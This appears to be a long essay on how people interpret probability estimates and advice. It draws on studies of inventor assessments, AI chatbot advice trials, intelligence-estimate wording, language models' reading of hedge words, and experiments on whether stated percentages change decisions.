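By the break-even formula, risking another $10,000 on an 8% chance is worthwhile only if success would bring a gain of more than $115,000. Few inventions earned close to that. In Cummer's data on annual sales, which included extra inventions that the staff already knew about, nearly a third of the products had sales of less than $5,000 in 1995. Åstebro and Koehler report that the few D-rated ideas that reached the market typically lost money, with a median return of −28.5%, compared with +26% for ideas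 rated A or B.

A median may not reflect a few enormous successes, which are the best financial argument for persisting. Astebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, calculated the returns on 1,091 inventions, of which 75 reached the market. Most of the 75 lost money, but six returned more than 1,400%. Because of those six, someone who had invested in all the inventions would have earned an average of 11.4% a year. That is less than the long-run return on other high-risk investments but more than the return on safe ones.

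But an inventor with one project doesn't receive that average, which also includes the highly rated ideas. Even if a D-rated idea that reached the market had been as likely as any other to be one of the six, an inventor who persisted would have had about a 0.6% chance of such a return. Åstebro and colleagues say follow-up data showed "little to no value" from continuing after the advice to stop.

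*Skewness seeking* (2015) reported a laboratory experiment in which students and executives took more risks when a lottery offered a small chance of a large prize. The results pointed to optimism and a tendency to treat different probabilities as more alike than they are, not to a love of risk for its own sake. Someone with that tendency might react to a 2% chance of success much as they would to a 10% chance. If some people do simply like long shots, a poor average return wouldn't make choosing one irrational for them.

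Inventors could also know things that the analysts didn't. The analysts never met the inventors, so they couldn't judge an inventor's skill at selling or know about a cousin who owned a factory. Åstebro and colleagues note that behaviour that looks overconfident is sometimes a reasonable response to limited information. But general optimism predicted who persisted, which would be odd if private knowledge of the project were the main reason for persisting. The low success rate among those who continued also suggests that their extra knowledge rarely changed the result.

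The case for persisting is stronger when the rewards aren't financial. Åstebro and colleagues review evidence that many owners accept lower earnings in exchange for independence and control over their work. They cite an estimate that people who had been in business for ten years had earned 35% less than they could have as employees. Cummer considered giving firmer advice to stop, but worried that clients would miss lessons that could help them later. An inventor who enjoys evenings in the garage may lose very little by continuing after a D. Putting in another $10,000 is much harder to defend, unless she knows something specific that the analyst missed.

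The baker's 35% chance is far better than most of these inventors had, but she can still separate the money she would risk from the time she would enjoy spending.

### Personal advice from a chatbot

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant trial of AI advice, which tested whether people follow the advice and whether they feel better afterwards. Its 2,302 participants were representative of the UK population. Each chose to answer questions about health, careers or relationships, then talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for 20 minutes.

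The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. In eight, the model discussed the chosen subject, and its instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether they included the person's background and earlier answers. The ninth group talked about hobbies and interests instead. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported what they had done.

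In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, where following advice might mean trying a new recipe. The 16-point difference is a better measure of the effect of discussing a personal problem than the 75.6% alone. Giving the model personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. People who had talked about their careers were less likely to follow the advice than those who had talked about their health (65% compared with 73%).

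People didn't seem much more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% said they followed advice that the researchers' automated grading classed as high-stakes, and 62% said they followed advice on problems they had described as very severe. However, nobody checked whether participants had actually done so, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers also blocked potentially harmful replies, so the trial can't show how people would have reacted to dangerous advice.

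Following the advice brought no lasting benefit over chatting about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Participants who followed the advice reported greater well-being than those who didn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group, possibly because people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better. A few weeks is too short to judge career advice, which may make someone's life harder before making it better.

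These results don't show that people trust a chatbot more than the inventors trusted their analysts. Many of the inventors were asked to abandon a project they had paid for, while most people in the trial discussed fairly low-stakes problems. The trial also gave participants advice rather than probabilities, so it didn't test whether they would have acted differently after hearing "a 35% chance."

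### Retirement projections

People planning for retirement often receive a percentage that covers many years. Planning software typically simulates many possible futures for investment returns and reports a "probability of success", the share of those futures in which the client's savings last until a chosen age. If the savings last in 800 of 1,000 simulated futures, the client is told 80%.

The remaining 20% may overstate the client's chance of ending up with nothing, because many simulations assume that she never changes her spending. Suppose she plans to take $40,000 a year from her savings until she is 95, and poor returns leave her with $440,000 at 80. Ignoring further returns, the money would run out at 91, so the software would count this as a failure. A real client would probably notice the problem at 80, and she could make the money last until 95 by cutting her withdrawals to about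 $29,000 a year.

A cut of more than a quarter could be a hardship for someone with little other income but a minor disappointment for someone with a good pension. The 80% doesn't reflect that difference, or the difference between savings that run out at 78 and savings that run out at 94. A client can learn more by asking how much less she would have to spend in the futures that count as failures, and how early she would need to start cutting back.

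## How people read words and numbers for probability

The Canadian inventors received a grade and a recommendation but no percentage, so each had to decide how bad "doubtful" was. Many human and AI advisers also use words such as "likely", "possible" and "a fair chance", which readers must interpret for themselves. US intelligence analysts noticed this problem in the 1950s, when their readers were deciding how to respond to possible wars.

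### Kent's table and the "fair chance"

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had also agreed to the phrase, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

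Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to assign fixed meanings to phrases for probability. They began with eleven phrases, decided that the evidence could never support such fine distinctions, and ended with five.

| Phrase | Chance | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
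| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent treated "likely" as a synonym for "probable" and "unlikely" for "probably not". The bakery's 35% would fall under "probably not". Kent wanted to keep "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, but he admitted that in ordinary speech it often means a low chance, somewhere below 40%, 30% or 20%.

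Some of Kent's colleagues liked the table, and others laughed at it. Those he called "poets" thought that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision, and that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully analysts chose their words. Kent gave up hope of printing the table in every estimate. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a CIA survey of the same vocabulary. The survey found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement on the other expressions.

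Ten years after the Yugoslav estimate, the heads of the US armed services, known as the Joint Chiefs of Staff, assessed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. Their memorandum of February 1961 gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, collapsed that April. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how differently people had read the phrase. David Gray, the officer who wrote the assessment, had meant it as a warning, in the sense that a C is a "fair" grade. He later told a historian that the Chiefs put the chance of success at about three in ten, and that he regretted not insisting on figures. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, also remembered taking it as a warning. The head of the Marines thought the plan should have worked, and President Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed it.

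All these recollections date from after the failure, when everyone had a reason to remember selectively, and Gray gave his about 15 years later. But before the invasion, its supporters quoted the phrase in their briefing papers, which they would hardly have done if it had read as a warning.

Friedman calls this a matter of semantics, but the memorandum was also unclear about what had a "fair chance" of happening. The Chiefs wrote that the air attacks, the parachute drop and the landing "should be successful" under certain conditions, but that ultimate success would depend on a popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. A hurried reader could easily think "fair chance" referred to the landing rather than the fall of Castro, and "ultimate" did not specify a date. Writing "30%" would have clarified "fair", but Kennedy would still have needed to ask what had a 30% chance of happening,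 and by when.

### The numbers people attach to the words

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) combined 20 studies in which people put numbers on 52 expressions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that the averages for most of these expressions were similar across groups of people. The biggest exception was "possible", which averaged about 37%, though few people gave an answer near that because most answers clustered near zero or 50%. Kent's two uses of the word may explain the split, with some people taking it to mean a low chance and others taking it to mean that the speaker can't say what the chance is.

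People don't read opposite words as exact opposites either. In Mosteller and Youtz's figures, the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%. At that total, a listener who reads "likely" as 67% would read "unlikely" as about 18%, not 33%. An adviser who switches from "success is unlikely" to "failure is likely" has changed the forecast a little, probably without noticing.

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies of 35 expressions. The average probability people assigned ranged from about 7% for "impossible" to about 95% for "definite", with the other words spread fairly evenly between them, though results differed a good deal from study to study. The order of the words is well established, but the boundaries between them are not. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia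 and colleagues, 2025) used that meta-analysis to make a scale for training AI models, with "possible" at 40–55% and "likely" at 55–70%. A 58% chance is "likely" on that scale but "about even" in Kent's table.

Stable averages are also little help to two people in conversation. The estimates of Kent's board members may have averaged close to 50%, but one member still expected an attack that another thought improbable.

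### Whether AI models use the words as people do

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI models interpret probability words as people do. Kejriwal (2026), in *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI*, reports that models agree with people about extreme words such as "impossible" but differ sharply on hedge words such as "maybe". Petridis and his co-authors conclude that models follow the human averages closely. The table's details of Kejriwal's study come from Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an account published by Kejriwal's university.

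| | Kejriwal | Petridis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA models, ERNIE-4.0 | 19 models, from Llama3-8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Prompts | 17 phrases in dozens of scenarios, some in Chinese | 11 words or short phrases on their own |
| Comparison | Each phrase tested for a significant difference from people | Average of all models set against the human average |
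| Result | 13 of the 17 phrases differ; GPT-4 often puts "likely" near 80%, people near 67% | Same order of words; most rated higher than by people; "possible" 51% against 37% |

Part of the conflict comes from the measures. A difference can be statistically reliable and still look small on a chart that runs from 0 to 100. The models in the second study also gave significantly higher numbers than people did. The published totals for pairs of opposites imply that the models' numbers for "likely", "unlikely", "probable" and "improbable" were about 4.5 points higher on average. A match was almost guaranteed for three of the eleven expressions ("impossible", "even chance" and "certain"), because the prompt explained what 0, 50 and 100 meant.

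Still, a gap of about 13 points for "likely" is much larger than 4.5, and the prompts probably account for some of that. A scenario, unlike a bare word, includes a claim, and the model's number may depend on how plausible it rates that claim. Petridis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Belem and co-authors in which models gave the same phrase a higher number when it was attached to a statement they treated as true. The effect was much smaller in people. Kejriwal also found that estimates shifted when the prompt changed from English to Chinese.

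The models differ too, but their age is a weak explanation. Ballon notes that GPT-3.5 sometimes came closer to people than the more advanced GPT-4. In the newer study, two small open models were furthest from the human figures on "unlikely" and "improbable". Neither study tested the same models with both kinds of prompt, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

The less reassuring study is closer to the situation of someone asking about a bakery, because she is giving the assistant a scenario. If the assistant writes "likely" to mean an 80% chance and she takes it to mean 65%, she will think her prospects are worse than the assistant estimated. If she also takes "unlikely" to mean a lower chance than the assistant intended, she will be too hopeful when it says that failure is "unlikely".

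All this assumes that the word stands for a definite percentage. To test that, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then separately asked what number the word meant. The best models' answers were within about five points of the original number on average. Four smaller models were off by 26 to 28 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

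Eikema and colleagues compared the strength of a model's hedges with how often its repeated answers to a trivia question agreed. On their scale, 1 means that the two match perfectly and 0.5 means that they are unrelated. Three small open models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and asking them to express their uncertainty raised the scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59. Training them on examples with suitable hedges within the sentences raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79. Large commercial assistants may do better, and results from trivia questions may not apply to forecasts. Still, a baker who reads that her plan is "likely to work" has good reason to ask what percentage the assistant means.

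### Same chance, opposite direction

Two phrases can stand for the same percentage but leave different impressions. "There is some chance that the bakery will pay your old salary" and "it is not certain that the bakery will pay your old salary" can both describe a 35% chance, but the first draws attention to the bakery succeeding and the second to it failing. Psychologists call this property directionality. When people are asked to complete a sentence, they tend to give reasons why the thing will happen after "it is possible, because" and reasons why it won't after "it is uncertain, because".

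Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, tested whether the way a probability is expressed affects the advice people give. Participants read about a woman with migraines who was considering a costly new treatment. They were told either that doctors saw "some possibility" that it would help her, that this was "quite uncertain", or that the probability was about 30–35%. About nine in ten of those who read "some possibility" would have advised her to try it, compared with about a third of those who read "quite uncertain". The group given the number fell in between. Yet people who translated the two phrases into percentages gave similar figures, so a table that matches phrases to percentages, like Kent's, wouldn't have revealed the difference.

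Numbers, like words, can draw attention to either success or failure. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of every 100 people who had surgery, 90 lived through the treatment, 68 were alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Other participants saw the same results as deaths, with 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Only 18% chose radiation when they read about survivors, but 44% did when they read about deaths. The ten early deaths from surgery seem to have weighed more heavily than the 90 early survivors, even though surgery offered the better chance of being alive at five years. The wording affected doctors about as much as patients.

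A reader can undo this kind of framing when the probability is a number, because she can work out that a 35% chance of success is a 65% chance of failure. She can't do that with "quite uncertain", which gives her no number to subtract from 100.

It can be reasonable to be swayed by a frame, because a speaker's choice of words can carry information. McKenzie and Nelson (2003), in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals*, found that people were more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it had started full, and that listeners inferred this from the phrase. A business adviser who says "65% of shops like this fail" may also be hinting that the rate is worse than usual. This inference is sound only if the speaker chose the frame for a reason, which is harder to assume of an assistant whose wording may just echo the question.

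### Misreading a percentage

People make other errors with bare percentages, and the most common may be to treat a high percentage as a promise. If an assistant gives each of ten plans a 70% chance of success, its estimates imply that about three will fail, but each of the ten users may conclude that her own plan will work. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed people forecasts of the same election either as a candidate's chance of winning or as an expected share of the vote. Those who saw the chance of winning were more certain of the result, and some confused the two figures.

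People who hear a forecast as a promise will call it wrong when the plan fails. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), participants read about a surgeon who went ahead with an operation that kills 8% of patients. They rated his decision as better when told that the patient had lived than when told that the patient had died, although the surgeon knew the same facts in both versions. The Chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a three in ten chance of success, so they should have expected it to fail, and its failure is only weak evidence about whether their estimate was good.

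A single outcome carries some information. Suppose one adviser gave the bakery a 35% chance of success and another gave it 60%. If the bakery succeeds, the second adviser gave that result a probability about 1.7 times as high as the first did (60/35). That is a small reason to prefer the second adviser, and a client who knew nothing else about them could reasonably act on it. Showing that 35% was a bad estimate would take far more evidence. A single outcome is enough only when the estimate was extreme, such as 1% for a business that succeeded or 99% for one that failed.

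A figure of 50% is ambiguous. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, argue that many people who answer "50" in surveys mean that they have no idea. People who use the number this way may well interpret it the same way when they hear it. Language models can also answer 50% for lack of information. When Petridis and colleagues asked the small model GPT-5.4 nano what probability "impossible" stood for, it sometimes answered 50%, on the grounds that it had no further context. But 50% can also be well supported, since about half of new US businesses last five years. A baker who hears "fifty-fifty" should ask whether the assistant based it on a survival rate or had no basis for an estimate.

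People may also misunderstand what a percentage refers to. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked passers-by in five cities what that forecast means. The intended meaning is that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow, but New York was the only city where most people chose it. Many people elsewhere thought that it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. A user could similarly take "35% in five years" to mean that the shop will reach 35% of her old salary.

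Readers overlook the period a probability covers just as easily, especially when the forecast covers a short period and the decision a long one. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, told some people the risk of dying on a single car trip, about one in 3.5 million, and others the risk over a lifetime of driving, about one in 100. The second group was more willing to wear seat belts, although the lifetime figure is the single-trip risk added up over many trips. A baker who hears "90%" and forgets that it covers only the first year would be making the same mistake.

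### Ranges, and words with numbers

Putting a number next to the word is the remedy with the best evidence. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements that used the US intelligence community's current vocabulary, in which each phrase has an official range. With the words alone, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time. When the range followed the word in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", they matched 66% of the time. A link to a full table, or a note that appeared when readers moused over the word, didn't help much, so Kent's plan to print his table inside the back cover would probably have failed even if the analysts who disliked numbers had agreed to it.

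In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues found something similar. They tested readers in 24 countries and 17 languages on statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. Readers took the verbal terms to mean chances closer to 50% than the panel intended, and adding the numerical ranges brought their readings nearer to the official meanings. The design of the tests partly explains both results, since anyone who sees the range in brackets can repeat it. But the adviser wants the reader to come away with the adviser's number, and copying achieves that.

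In these experiments, the range in brackets defines a word. If an assistant says "about 35%, perhaps 25–45%", the range shows how unsure the assistant is of its own estimate. Such a range can help a baker judge whether a trial run is worthwhile, but it is easy to misread. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found that many people treat every value in a range as equally likely, even when the middle is the best estimate. Dieckmann and other colleagues later found that readers also tend to favour the part of a range that suits what they already believe. A baker who longs to open the shop may focus on 45%, while her worried husband focuses on 25%. Stating the central figure along with the range makes this harder to do.

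Some officials doubt that percentages help. In April 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. As Friedman recounts, one CIA official said 95% and the agency's deputy director about 60%. Sceptical review teams went as low as 30% or 40%, while others clustered around 70% or 80%. Obama said the discussion had produced more confusion instead of more certainty, and he later complained that the figures had "disguised uncertainty". James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, didn't find the percentages particularly meaningful because they were all subjective judgments.

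Using words instead of numbers would have made that meeting calmer, but mostly by hiding the disagreement, as the phrase "serious possibility" had done in 1951. The president struggled because nobody had explained why the estimates differed or how to combine them. A user who asks three assistants the same question and gets 25%, 35% and 60% is in much the same position. She can average the figures, but she will learn more by asking each assistant how it arrived at its estimate.

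## Experiments on whether stated probabilities change decisions

Adding a probability to advice may change how much people trust the advice, what they choose and how good their choices are. These effects don't always occur together. A baker might trust an assistant's advice more because it included a probability, but still open her shop as planned. Or the figure might persuade her to drop a plan worth trying. To measure these effects, researchers randomly assign people to receive the same advice with or without a probability, then compare the two groups.

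### Whether people mark down an uncertain adviser

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, tested whether advisers lose their audience by admitting uncertainty, as many of them expect. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones, but not of advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. Chicago Booth's summary of the research, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, notes one exception, which is that people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably". When people chose between two advisers, most picked the one who included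 uncertainty.

People seem to accept uncertainty about an event more readily than an adviser's doubts about their own judgment. These results suggest that users would rate "I'm not sure, but maybe 35%" lower than "There is about a 35% chance" as an answer about the bakery's prospects, even if the first answer more accurately conveys how little the assistant knows.

### Adding a range to a best guess

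People can rate an adviser highly and still ignore the advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) measured whether people followed it, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In ten of the studies, US sports fans made predictions, such as the total points scored in a football game. In most of these, they then saw an adviser's best guess beside their own and chose which to submit for a small cash prize. The adviser was usually a statistical model. Some people saw only the best guess, such as 45 points, while others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. The last two studies asked about COVID-19 deaths and the preferences of other survey respondents.

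The range made people slightly more likely to follow the advice. In the sports studies, they chose the adviser's guess over their own about 3 percentage points more often when it came with a range. The difference was in that direction in nine of the ten studies and statistically significant in five. The tenth sports study measured how far people moved from their own forecast towards the advice:

Weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (adviser's forecast − first forecast)

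A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. The range raised the weight by 0.03 to 0.04. Suppose the baker thinks her chance is 60%, the assistant's estimate is 35%, and she moves a third of the way toward it, to 52%. An extra weight of 0.04 would lower her estimate by one more point, to 51%. She would still open the shop, because her break-even probability is 40% and her estimate would fall below that only if the weight were above 0.8.

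Following the advice usually helped, because in every study where Gaertig and Simmons set out to give good advice, the adviser's guesses were closer to the results than the participants' own. They also gave some people random advice, and those people would have done better to trust their own guesses. The effect of the range didn't depend on the quality of the advice, so an assistant that adds "25–45%" to a baseless figure might gain about as much persuasiveness from the range as one that has looked up survival rates.

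The ranges in these studies described quantities that people could soon observe, such as a score. A range around a probability may affect people differently, because nobody can observe whether the bakery's true chance was between 25% and 45%.

### When confidence persuades

Other experiments suggest that confidence is persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons review research on the "confidence heuristic", the assumption that people who show more confidence know more. In some of these studies, people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily find out how accurate the advisers were.

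A few results can remove that advantage. Suppose one adviser gives each of five plans a 90% chance, another gives each of them 60%, and three of the five succeed. That result is almost five times as probable under the second adviser's figures, so anyone who sees it has a good reason to prefer the second adviser. But a baker who sees only her own shop learns less, and she has to wait five years. If her shop succeeds, which has a 60% chance of happening if the second adviser is right, the result favours the overconfident adviser by 1.5 to 1. An overconfident adviser can therefore lose credibility within weeks when predicting football matches, but may never lose it when advising small businesses.

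The experiments on track records only partly support this account. In one of Gaertig and Simmons's baseball studies, some people first saw the model's recent predictions next to the results. The share of choices that followed the model rose by 9 percentage points, about three times the typical effect of a range. However, the results also showed them how many hits a game usually has, which nobody had told them, so they may have learned about baseball as well as about the model. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes an experiment by Önkal and colleagues in which people gave more weight to a forecaster whose good record they had experienced, but no less weight to one with a poor record.

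Better forecasters don't necessarily persuade people either. *Do People Listen to Cassandra?* (2025), a paper on persuasion in geopolitical forecasting, argues that accuracy alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In the tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters and subject experts failed to persuade each other even though, as Karger and colleagues note, they had incentives to share their best arguments. They disagreed most about the distant future, where neither group had a track record.

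### Percentages instead of words

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether people decide differently when they read percentages instead of words. Critics had worried that percentages would make shaky judgments look scientific and so encourage people to act on them. Participants read about invented military proposals (a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency) and rated their support for each on a seven-point scale. Some read words such as "likely", and others read percentages the researchers had matched to those words.

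The percentages had the opposite effect or none. They lowered average support by 0.45 points among 1,458 people recruited online, and from 5.33 to 4.52 among 199 students on a military course, who read only the hostage case. Support fell by only 0.10 points among 208 national security officials at another military college, who read all three cases, and that drop could easily be due to chance.

The results from the two groups of officials are closer than those averages suggest. On the version of the hostage case that both groups read, support fell by 0.81 points in one group and 0.92 in the other. In the larger group, the percentages made almost no difference to average support for the drone strike or the aid. The effect of a percentage may therefore vary greatly from one decision to another.

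Simple arithmetic may explain part of the drop in the hostage case. Some people read that there was a 65% chance that the hostages were in the compound, and an 80% chance that soldiers could rescue them if they were there. Multiplying the two gives a 52% chance of success. Other people read "likely" and "very likely", which both sound encouraging but can't be multiplied.

The words may also have suggested better odds than the numbers did. Friedman and colleagues matched "unlikely" to 35%, but people take it to mean about 16% on average, according to Mosteller and Youtz's figures. Someone who read that the raid was "unlikely" to hurt civilians may have imagined about half the risk of someone who read "35%". So some of the extra caution could have come from the higher risk rather than the use of numbers.

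People who read percentages were also more willing to wait for more information. Among the 199 students, support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. It is unclear whether this improved their decisions, because the cases had no right answer, and Friedman and colleagues point out that acting on incomplete information is sometimes correct. For a baker with a 35% chance of success, waiting would be sensible if the break-even probability were 40%, but a mistake if it were 20%.

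In a second experiment, participants gave their own probabilities, which the researchers could score. They answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven phrases, which the researchers later converted into numbers. Those who gave percentages had worse Brier scores, by 14% among the officials and 11% among the people recruited online, mainly because their answers were more extreme. The officials' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for officials who used phrases. Among people who scored better than the median, the two methods did equally well.

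Friedman and colleagues suspected that training could reduce the problem. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) later studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their assessments. A baker who writes down her own percentage before asking the assistant probably hasn't had even that much training, so she should suspect that her figure is too extreme if it is near 0% or 100%.

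### How people judge an AI's confidence

When a person gives advice, listeners can hear hesitation or see a frown, but chatbots provide fewer of these signs, so users have to rely on other cues. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes an experiment by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, in which participants watched people or AI systems make decisions and judged how confident the decision-makers were. Participants thought both were more confident when they answered quickly or seemed to find the decision easy, even when this was not justified. A chatbot's speed also depends on the length of its reply and how busy its servers are, so a quick "35%" is no sign of a well-founded estimate. This part of the research measured how confident the AI seemed, not whether people followed its advice.

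A chatbot's statements about its own ability can also mislead people. Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It* reports a study by Trent Cash and colleagues in which chatbots and people estimated their scores before and after each of several tasks. In a drawing game, Google's Gemini predicted it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised about one, and then estimated that it had recognised more than 14. After a task, people tended to move their estimates towards their real scores, but Gemini and ChatGPT often didn't. The models are now old, though, and across all the tasks the chatbots' confidence was slightly more accurate than people's. The study didn't test whether the chatbots' overconfidence changed users' decisions.

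Asking the assistant for its reasons doesn't solve the problem. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer. If the assistant says that local competition lowered the bakery's chance to 35%, the baker can count the competitors, but she can't be sure that competition affected the figure.

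### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how AI advice affects whether people answer a question at all. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six difficult questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know. Some had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model whose name they never saw. The researchers deliberately chose questions that this model almost always got wrong.

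In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI tool failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for saying "I don't know". The table gives each result as a share of all questions.

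| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, people rate their confidence (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, reminder of the payment rule at every question (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
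| AI answer appears automatically (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered nearly every question but were right much less often than people without it. The people without AI got more answers right even though they answered fewer questions, so people with AI must have given up some correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Having money at stake helped a little, as people with AI got more answers right and those who could choose whether to consult it did so less often. But people with AI still said "I don't know" far less often than people without it.

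Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only when a person is more than 50% likely to be right. The averages in the table imply that people without AI lost between 3 and 8 cents over the six questions and people with AI lost between 36 and 39 cents, when saying "I don't know" every time would have lost them nothing.

The confidence ratings help explain why people took such bad bets. With no money at stake, people without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right. People with AI rated theirs at 76 and got 10% right. The scale didn't ask for a probability, so the ratings and accuracy are only roughly comparable, but the AI's answers clearly made people much too sure of themselves.

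Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond, though they leave the mechanism open. The confidence ratings also fit a simpler explanation, that people kept the same threshold and wrongly believed they had passed it. With money at stake, average confidence among people with AI was 74, well above the break-even point. Reminding people what a mistake costs should work if they have become less careful, but if they believe the AI too readily, they need to know how often it's wrong.

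These experiments don't show that AI advice usually makes people worse off. The more advanced models the researchers tried often answered most of the questions correctly, although all of them failed on the hardest one. Participants had no particular reason to expect a wrong answer. People also normally say "I don't know" less often after consulting a source, and none of the experiments included a group that could ask a person or use an ordinary search engine, so they can't show that the effect is specific to AI.

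Still, people don't usually defer to advice this much. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. One possible reason for the difference is that Gaertig and Simmons's sports fans had to commit to a forecast before they saw any advice, whereas the film questions were obscure and people could ask the AI before thinking of an answer. A baker who writes down her own estimate first may more easily notice when she disagrees with the assistant, even if her figure is too extreme.

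For her, postponing the decision, perhaps by running a market stall for three months, is the equivalent of saying "I don't know". In the military experiment, everyone received advice and only its form varied. Friedman and colleagues' participants became more willing to wait when they read percentages. The film experiments compared wrong AI advice with none, and access to the AI's answers made people much less willing to hold back. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the comparisons were different. The film experiments didn't vary how certain the AI's answers sounded, so they leave open whether a stated probability, such as "a 20% chance that the uniform is green", would have made people more careful.

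### Testing a decision that takes years

All these experiments used short tasks, and none followed a personal decision for years. The football fans could see the results within days, and the military proposals were invented. The trial in which people discussed their own problems with GPT-4o lasted two to three weeks. Researchers followed the Canadian inventors for much longer, but nobody assigned their ratings at random.

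A long trial could start by measuring what users decide. Suppose 50% of would-be bakers open a shop when an assistant discusses their plans without giving a percentage, and 45% do when it adds that they have about a 35% chance of success. A trial would need about 1,560 people in each group to detect that difference by the usual statistical standards.

Testing whether the percentage left people better off would be far harder. In the earlier example, a shop with a 35% chance loses $5,000 on average, so preventing five openings among every hundred people would save only $250 per person on average. Because individual results would range from a loss of $40,000 to a gain of $60,000, a trial would have to follow about 270,000 people in each group for five years to detect that saving.

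Researchers could run a smaller test, taking months instead of years, by asking people what they stand to gain and lose before telling them the 35% estimate. If the percentage helps people choose well, those with a break-even probability above 35% should become less likely to open a shop, and those with a lower one should become more likely to. If both groups become more cautious, the percentage is discouraging some people for whom the risk is worth taking. The test couldn't show whether 35% was the right figure.

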